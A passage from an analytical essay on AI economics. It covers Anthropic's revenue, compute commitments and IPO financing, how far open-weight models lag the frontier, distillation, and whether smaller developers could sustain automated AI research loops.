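In the first row, research alone returns 0.56 and compute purchases return 0.85, but together they return well over one. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the lower rows deserve more weight. Some revenue growth would also happen without better models, because businesses take time to adopt the ones they already have. Nobody has measured how much, and depending on the amount, the total could be above or below one.

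Across the whole economy, the loop looks much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Developers also collect only part of the value they create, since people would demand far more money to give up chatbots than they pay to use them. For now, AI companies can buy more chips mainly because customers and investors are moving money to them from other uses.

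### Why this loop takes years

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, follows the loop through investment, automation and output. Investment buys chips, chip factories and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model charges adjustment costs, meaning that fast expansion costs more than slow expansion. A common textbook version, for a developer that already has chips worth $K$ and buys another $I$ in a year, is

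$$\text{total cost} = I + \frac{\phi}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K},$$

where $\phi$ sets the penalty for hurrying. If $\phi$ is 1, doubling a $10 billion stock of chips within a year costs $15 billion. Spreading the purchases evenly over two years costs about $12.1 billion. Anthropic paid a similar penalty when it rented short-term compute at premium prices in the third quarter of 2026.

In GATE, a hypothetical planner chooses the investments that do most for people's consumption over time, and adjustment costs give the planner a reason to spread purchases out. The planner normally knows the future. With an optional part of the model turned on, the planner is unsure how much work a given amount of compute can automate and updates its beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to moderate investment. Competition could increase investment, since a developer that fears losing customers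 may buy faster than a planner would, but GATE doesn't model rival developers.

Physical delays add to these costs. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a very large data centre takes about two years to build. Some of the chips it has already arranged to use will arrive between 2028 and 2031. An automated researcher's discovery could be used in the next training run, but compute bought with extra revenue may not be available until a data centre is built and connected to the grid. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that loops outside algorithmic research could take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for the algorithmic loop.

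A developer can shorten the wait by ordering chips before it has the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company had to book most of that capacity around the end of 2024 or in the first half of 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, so the orders depended on investors' belief that revenue would grow.

### Anthropic's revenue catches up

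By the time the compute arrived, customers could pay for much of it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Compute costs fell from 201 per cent of its revenue to 55 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Existing customers drove much of the growth, and a typical group of them spent about nine times as much as a year before.

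Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for marketing, partners' fees and the cost of serving customers, up from 2 cents a year earlier. That left about $10.8 billion in the half-year, more than the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit. The table extends the series to the third quarter with figures from the amended filing. The compute costs for the first two quarters come from the published ratio and the half-year total.

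| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic had fixed most of its capacity in advance, so when demand surged, the same compute brought in more money. The rise to $2.08 therefore does not mean that each chip became five times as useful. The ratio fell when demand exceeded capacity and Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute. Anthropic named this compute as a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss, and the charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Its adjusted operating margin fell from about 19 to 15 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into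 IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

These swings also show how unstable the economic elasticity is. If Anthropic's models improved by 14 points while its revenue grew 14-fold, the training-compute channel alone contributed about 1.2, enough for acceleration without any contribution from research. Revenue growth in the third quarter was equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year, which lowers the figure to 0.7. The 1.2 probably includes the effect of customers switching from rivals, and an entire industry can't grow that way. The 0.7 may be too low, because a shortage of compute limited what Anthropic could sell.

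### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Buying compute ahead of revenue is risky if growth slows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could go bankrupt if its forecast is off by a year, or if it plans for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold. For example, a developer with revenue of $10 billion might commit to $80 billion of compute for next year because it expects revenue of $100 billion. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the developer will be $30 billion short before it pays any staff.

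Before Anthropic disclosed a total, several news organisations published estimates of its commitments, which differ mainly in which contracts they include. Hindustan Times gives Bloomberg's figure, thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s, and IBTimes UK gives Reuters'.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | $417 billion | Commitments made since the end of 2025, under agreements lasting one to 20 years |
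| *Wall Street Journal* | About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years |
| Reuters | At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| Tom's Hardware | $782–807 billion | Deals named in the first public filing, including maximum amounts and estimates |
| Anthropic's amended filing | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

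The *New York Times* reached the same upper figure, $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. That tally includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips, and Tom's Hardware also counts more than $20 billion for chips from AMD. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own total leaves out both deals because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. Adding them would bring the total to between $1.04 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

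Only about $70 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The annual cost will rise as suppliers deliver capacity, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all of it is available. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

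Most of the contracts are hard for Anthropic to get out of. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX. Either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

### Who supplies the money

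By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors' money had mainly served to make the company's commitments to suppliers credible, while revenue covered most of its actual spending.

Anthropic has since gone public. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the rest went to existing shareholders. A private sale of shares to suppliers and other companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, brought the total to about $107 billion.

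Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts the company's cash after the listing at about $230 billion. That is more than three times its commitments due over the next 12 months, but only about a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, partly because a public company can borrow more easily.

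Suppliers and lenders already provide much of the finance. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't pay, the new company can sell the equipment. If the sale raises less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will make up the difference. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that this could cost Broadcom about $43 billion.

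Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9 per cent, but it rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Anthropic would then have less money for chips, both because it was earning less than planned and because annual interest on the full amount would rise from about $3.8 billion to about $5.5 billion.

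OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so no comparable public account exists of its compute commitments or how fast it is spending its cash. In October 2026 it told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That would put it close to Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

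OpenAI has also cut the prices of its cheaper models, and said that usage rose as a result. Whether this helps pay for chips depends on how much usage rises. If a developer halves its price, usage has to double to keep revenue the same, and the developer then has to serve twice as many requests.

### What could stop the growth

Investors could withdraw before revenue catches up. Early in October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After the company had briefed them on its finances, and after technology shares had fallen sharply on 5 November, some considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion. A strong first day also doesn't reliably predict later demand for shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites the bank Truist's study of 32 of the largest listings, in which more than half of the shares fell by at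 least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

Anthropic could also lose customers. Five of them accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

Even with enough money, developers might not get enough chips or power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, too slowly for frontier training runs to keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. That may reduce objections that data centres raise household bills, but the upgrades still take time to build.

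Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend. The effect on total capacity has probably been small so far, but a national restriction could be much harder to avoid than local opposition.

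A developer may also choose to slow down. After the listing, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. That promise will be expensive to keep, because Anthropic's contracts require it to pay most of the bills whether or not it is training a new model. It could use the spare chips to serve customers during a pause, but if the pause were long, it could still lose sales to rivals that released better models.

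Spending on AI would eventually outgrow the economy, which Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls "running out of GDP". Anthropic spent on compute at an annual rate of about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If that rate grew 3.5-fold each year, it would pass 1 per cent of today's world output, roughly $1 trillion, in about three years. Less than four years later it would equal the whole of that output. Growth in spending must therefore slow long before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

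Once developers spend the largest share of economic output they can, their spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 3 per cent a year and chips improved 1.49-fold a year, the compute they could buy would grow about 1.5-fold a year. At the usual relationship between compute and ECI scores, that would add less than 3 ECI points a year, compared with more than 10 from fivefold growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a seven-year delay to AI that reliably completes month-long tasks in a milder case, in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing but more slowly than before.

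### If the funding stopped

A loss of funding would probably slow frontier AI progress gradually, over a year or two, because developers would keep receiving compute they had already ordered. Existing chips would keep working, and customers would still pay to use the models. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, so it could continue some research without new investment.

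The slowdown would become clearer once the ordered capacity had arrived. Growth in training compute accounts for 5 to 10 of the 14 ECI points the frontier gains each year, depending on which slope is right. If budgets stayed flat while chips improved, compute would add only 1 to 3 points a year. The total gain would fall to between 6 and 10 points a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, since researchers would have less compute for experiments than they had expected.

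One developer could lose ground much faster than the frontier as a whole. At full delivery, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027, either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice. A developer that lost that much capacity might have to cancel a training run or turn customers away within months.

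If a developer failed financially, a better-funded rival could rent its chips, perhaps at a lower price. Nvidia's chips would be easier to rent out again than Google's TPUs, which fewer developers can use. But if investors abandoned the whole industry at once, few rivals might be able to pay for either. Broadcom, which supplies chips, would also bear some of the losses through its guarantees, so a financial failure could delay new hardware even for developers that still had money.

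## How far falling costs let smaller developers catch up

Even if only a few developers can keep paying for frontier training runs, others can later reach the same capabilities for much less money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to train each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the largest spenders as well as the smallest.

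Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Through this access effect, a student could afford to train a model that had once needed a small grant. But a laboratory that still had $1,000 to spend could train a far better one.

Pilz and colleagues show how the effects combine by imagining a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As costs fall, the large investor is the first to reach a new capability. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, when the other two already have more advanced capabilities. Falling costs therefore give small developers access to older capabilities but not to the newest ones.

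Smaller developers can catch up when useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them.

The leading developers have other advantages. Their budgets grow faster, some use chips of their own design, and they keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023.

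### How the lag grows when budgets diverge

Take two developers that start level. The cost of a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year for both. The follower keeps its budget flat, while the leader raises its own 3.5-fold a year. After $t$ years the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of $4.5^t$ and the leader's by $15.75^t$. If the leader reaches some level at time $t_L$, the follower reaches it at

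$$t_F = t_L \times \frac{\ln 15.75}{\ln 4.5} \approx 1.83\,t_L.$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with shared algorithms that improve tenfold a year instead of threefold.

| Leader reaches the level | Follower reaches it, algorithms 3-fold a year | Follower reaches it, algorithms 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 1.8 | Year 1.5 |
| Year 2 | Year 3.7 | Year 2.9 |
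| Year 3 | Year 5.5 | Year 4.4 |

For each year that the leader advances, the lag grows by about 10 months in the first case and a little under six in the second. Faster shared progress shortens this lag, but it doesn't shrink the difference between the two models on any given day. The leader's advantage in effective compute still grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 8 ECI points a year at the usual slope.

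*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two meanings of "lag". A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and a forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. At the end of year two in the first case, the backward-looking lag is 11 months and the forward-looking lag is 20 months. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

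In practice, followers increase their budgets too. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, the lag stays at about 10 months. Whether smaller developers fall further behind therefore depends on how fast their own spending grows, as well as on how fast training gets cheaper.

### When the gap stops mattering

A widening gap in compute need not mean a widening gap in anything a user would notice. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make AI models converge. A "meek" model is one trained on a small, fixed budget. They compare its error at predicting text with that of a frontier model whose budget grows about 3.57-fold a year. With $C_0$ for the compute both start with, and $A$ and $\alpha$ now standing for the constants of a scaling law, the difference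 in error after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L = A\left(3.92^t C_0\right)^{-\alpha} - A\left((3.92 \times 3.57)^t C_0\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

The 3.92 is the yearly gain both models get from better chips and algorithms. The frontier model removes most of its avoidable error early, so it has little left to remove, while the meek model keeps improving. The table applies their constants to a starting budget of $1,000.

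| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | About $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years, roughly halves by year ten and has almost gone by year 20. In practice it would close sooner, because no leader could keep raising its budget at that rate for so long. The timing also depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older estimate of $\alpha$, the gap peaks after about ten years.

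People who only want to use a good model catch up sooner. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, someone with a fixed budget can run one ten times larger, which under Chinchilla scaling took 100 times the compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this. The scores of models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had moved closer to the best scores overall. When they instead compared models by size, a rough guide to training compute, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap may have been growing.

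They also doubt that the argument covers newer kinds of training. It assumes that every model learns to predict the same body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that are not in that text.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including all three of the original researchers, revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Their main result is that the gap always closes eventually on measures with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 per cent, but usually persists on measures without one, such as the length of task an AI can finish.

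Both kinds of measure can reflect the same ability. If an AI has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of failing at each step, the longest job it can finish half the time has about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. In this hypothetical example, the leader's error rate falls faster than the follower's.

| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step job | Longest job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, earlier | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
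| Leader, earlier | 0.1% | 99.0% | 690 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 690 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,000 steps |

The leader's advantage shrinks from almost nine percentage points to one for people who only need 10-step jobs, but grows from 10 times to 100 times for people who want to hand over the longest possible job.

For measures that have no upper limit and grow fairly regularly, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes exactly when the measure grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The first logarithm roughly counts the zeros in the amount of compute, so $10^{25}$ becomes 25. The second rises by the same amount each time that count doubles, so going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{50}$ adds only as much as going from $10^{12.5}$ to $10^{25}$.

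In the two-developer example, the leader adds zeros to its compute 1.83 times as fast as the follower, so its total number of zeros eventually approaches 1.83 times the follower's. On a measure that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, that constant ratio becomes a constant gap, which never closes. Hardly any open-ended measure that people care about grows more slowly than that. The ECI grows much faster, with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in the example keeps widening on the ECI.

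The right measure depends on what the user needs. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A stronger program would still beat the phone, but someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need one. Pilz and colleagues cite trading and litigation as fields where being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward. Much ordinary office work is closer to playing chess against people, where a stronger program isn't needed. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

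Some dangerous abilities have a threshold, and a model that reaches it can do harm even if a closed model could do better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

These results concern the long run, and the formulas can't reliably predict when gaps will close. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. If compute grows 15.75-fold a year, that would take about 20 months, and the length of task an AI can finish would double no faster. But METR's time horizon, which measures that length, has been doubling every 131 days. The formula must be missing much of what has driven recent progress, probably including reinforcement learning. This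 doesn't affect the proof about which gaps close.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best available data on followers come from open-weight models. Most of the strongest are made by Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of those companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined.

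The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

| Measure | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
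|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| ECI, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its own tests. The October figure comes from different tests, so it can't show that the gap has widened again. The open models were also cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

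The lag can look smaller in months than in points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Part of the reason is probably that new models jump past a given score instead of just reaching it. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, by nearly two points. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

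An outside comparison on another index showed the same pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The 8-point gap is still smaller than a tenfold difference in compute should produce. At 6.5 points per e-fold, it corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute, so followers seem to make up the remaining factor of about three by other means. But if the slope is half as steep, 8 points correspond to a nearly 12-fold difference, and the gap is no longer evidence that followers are catching up by other means.

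### Why tests may understate the gap

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and a follower that needs to prove itself on a small budget has good reason to. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The trends were similar, but the gap was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks. If Epoch AI's four-month estimate is too low by the same factor, the gap could be seven or eight months.

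Tests may also underestimate open models. Private testers often send their questions to outside companies that host the models, to keep the questions from the developer, and some hosts may run the models badly. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not try to get the best performance out of each one.

How close Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, comes to the leading models depends on the test. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which Axios described as a rival to the leading American models on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart then tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 did not gain full control in any of them,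 while the most capable closed models averaged 20. On a 32-step simulated attack, K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

K3 beat every earlier open model on the same tests, so it is a real advance despite the gap. We would expect this pattern from the step-by-step arithmetic, since two models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones.

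Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If they are right, open models were further behind in early 2025 than their scores suggested, and have since become more useful than a steady lag of a few months would imply.

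### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with a reported training cost of $5.6 million. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final run and, as DeepSeek states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and data costs.

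DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its final training run leaves out costs that could be much larger. If the run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total compute cost would be $56 million. Buying enough chips to finish the run's 2.8 million chip-hours in two months would cost about $57 million, at $30,000 a chip. A newcomer with only $5.6 million could have rented the chips for the run, but it would have needed to know in advance exactly what to run.

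Investors took the figure as a sign that frontier AI no longer needed so much money. Amodei replied in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He argued that companies put such savings into training smarter models, because a more intelligent system is so valuable, and so end up spending more. This is the performance effect, though Amodei has an interest in selling expensive models. Spending figures since then support his argument. Anthropic spent almost four times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, although the cost of a given capability had kept falling.

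Even less cost information is available for recent open models. For Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, Epoch AI estimates training compute of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and gives no price. V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the six-operations rule, so at the same cost per operation, K2.5's final run would have cost about 10 million dollars. This extrapolation leaves out the same costs as DeepSeek's figure.

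K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, less than two points below GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier and used an estimated 11 times as much compute. It also scored slightly above Grok 4, which used 86 times as much. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so neither ratio is a reliable measure of progress. Still, a company can evidently get close to the frontier of about six months earlier with a final training run that costs tens of millions of dollars or less.

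Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to governments and conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. They estimate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would take single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. The drop may be even larger, since GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million, and three years of 4.5-fold annual declines would bring that below $500,000. But they don't think a country could acquire the leading laboratories' know-how with money alone.

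### Learning from the leader's models

Smaller developers can copy the leaders' ideas or distil their models by training on the models' output. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho considers whether either method could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy too, especially from open models. And even a follower that understands a new method immediately still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the frontier will have advanced another 3.5 ECI points by then. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

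Distillation is more one-sided, because the follower gains from the leader's model and the leader gains little in return. It also takes little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens of them.

How much compute this saves is unclear. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and tested them on mathematics.

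| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition problems) | MATH (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's performance on the easier problems but lost almost two-thirds of the score on the harder ones. Savings measured on a single benchmark are therefore easy to exaggerate. Ho guesses from broader evidence, which he calls patchy, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. His estimate is consistent with the factor of three implied by the ECI, though both numbers are rough.

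Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. A follower needs better ideas or more compute to overtake the leader, because imitation alone is not enough. Ho doubts that Chinese companies will narrow the compute gap much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Leaders may also pull away by using their best models in their own research.

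A follower can distil a leader's model only if it has access to it. Leaders could keep their best systems for their own staff or chosen customers, and governments can cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone, and foreign customers did not get Fable back until 1 July. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded, which is one reason some customers accept models that are a few months behind the leaders'.

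## Which developers could sustain compounding self-improvement

A developer that wants its AI systems to keep improving their successors has to pay for research every month, whereas matching last year's frontier model takes only one training run. The research requires inference compute to run AI researchers, experimental compute to test their ideas, and training runs large enough to use the ideas that work. Falling costs make last year's model cheaper to match, but they may not make this research affordable, because its cost depends partly on what the leaders are doing.

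### What a research loop needs

Running the AI researchers is probably the easiest part. If a model uses a million tokens to do an hour of a researcher's work, and a million tokens cost $3 (both figures are invented), a 2,000-hour year of research costs $6,000. Anthropic's roughly $25 billion a year of compute spending would then pay for about 4 million AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute would sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

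The table compares two hypothetical developers that divide their compute budgets the same way. Each experiment costs $5 million, 1% as much as a $500 million frontier run.

| Use of compute | Share of budget | Developer with $100 million a year | Developer with $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | About 4,000 | About 420,000 |
| Experiments | 50% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Final training run | 25% | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

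Both developers have about 400 AI researchers for every experiment, so the smaller one has enough researchers. But if one idea in 50 works when tested at this size, the larger developer finds 20 useful ideas a year and the smaller one finds one every five years. The smaller developer's final run also has a hundredth of the compute, so its model scores about 30 ECI points lower at the usual slope.

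If $5 million experiments stayed informative, falling costs would let the smaller developer run more of them each year. If useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, it could run fewer. After two years of 3.5-fold annual growth, an experiment a hundredth the size of a frontier run would cost $61 million, more than the smaller developer's experimental budget. Whitfill and Wu found inconclusive evidence on this bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

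Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid training runs of three months or more by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. A small developer could avoid part of the training cost by doing this with an open-weight model, which would put it only a few months behind the frontier on many tests. It would still have to pay for reinforcement learning and experiments.

Frontier companies also have a head start in automating AI research. Chan and colleagues note that these companies have unmatched data on how their own researchers work, which they can use to build AI researchers. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

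### Why a small loop may be too slow

The usual conditions for self-sustaining acceleration don't include a minimum size, so a small laboratory could in principle meet them as easily as a large one. What size affects is speed. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with a fraction $s$ of the leader's staff and chips does a fraction $s$ of the research at each level of technology. To make the same progress it therefore takes

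$$s^{-\lambda}$$

times as long, where $\lambda$ is 1 if researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work, and lower if they do.

In the earlier example of full automation, a developer with a return to research of 1.2 needed 6.3 months to double its efficiency ten times. A developer with a tenth of its resources would need 63 months. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would produce the same thousandfold gain in about 76 months, so the smaller developer would finish only about a year sooner than if it copied what others publish. A developer with less than a twelfth of the leader's resources would get there faster by copying.

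The one-twelfth figure illustrates how a minimum scale can arise and is not an estimate of that scale. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources would take only about three times as long, so a much smaller loop could be worth running. If the leaders stopped publishing, copying would become slower, which would also make a small loop more attractive.

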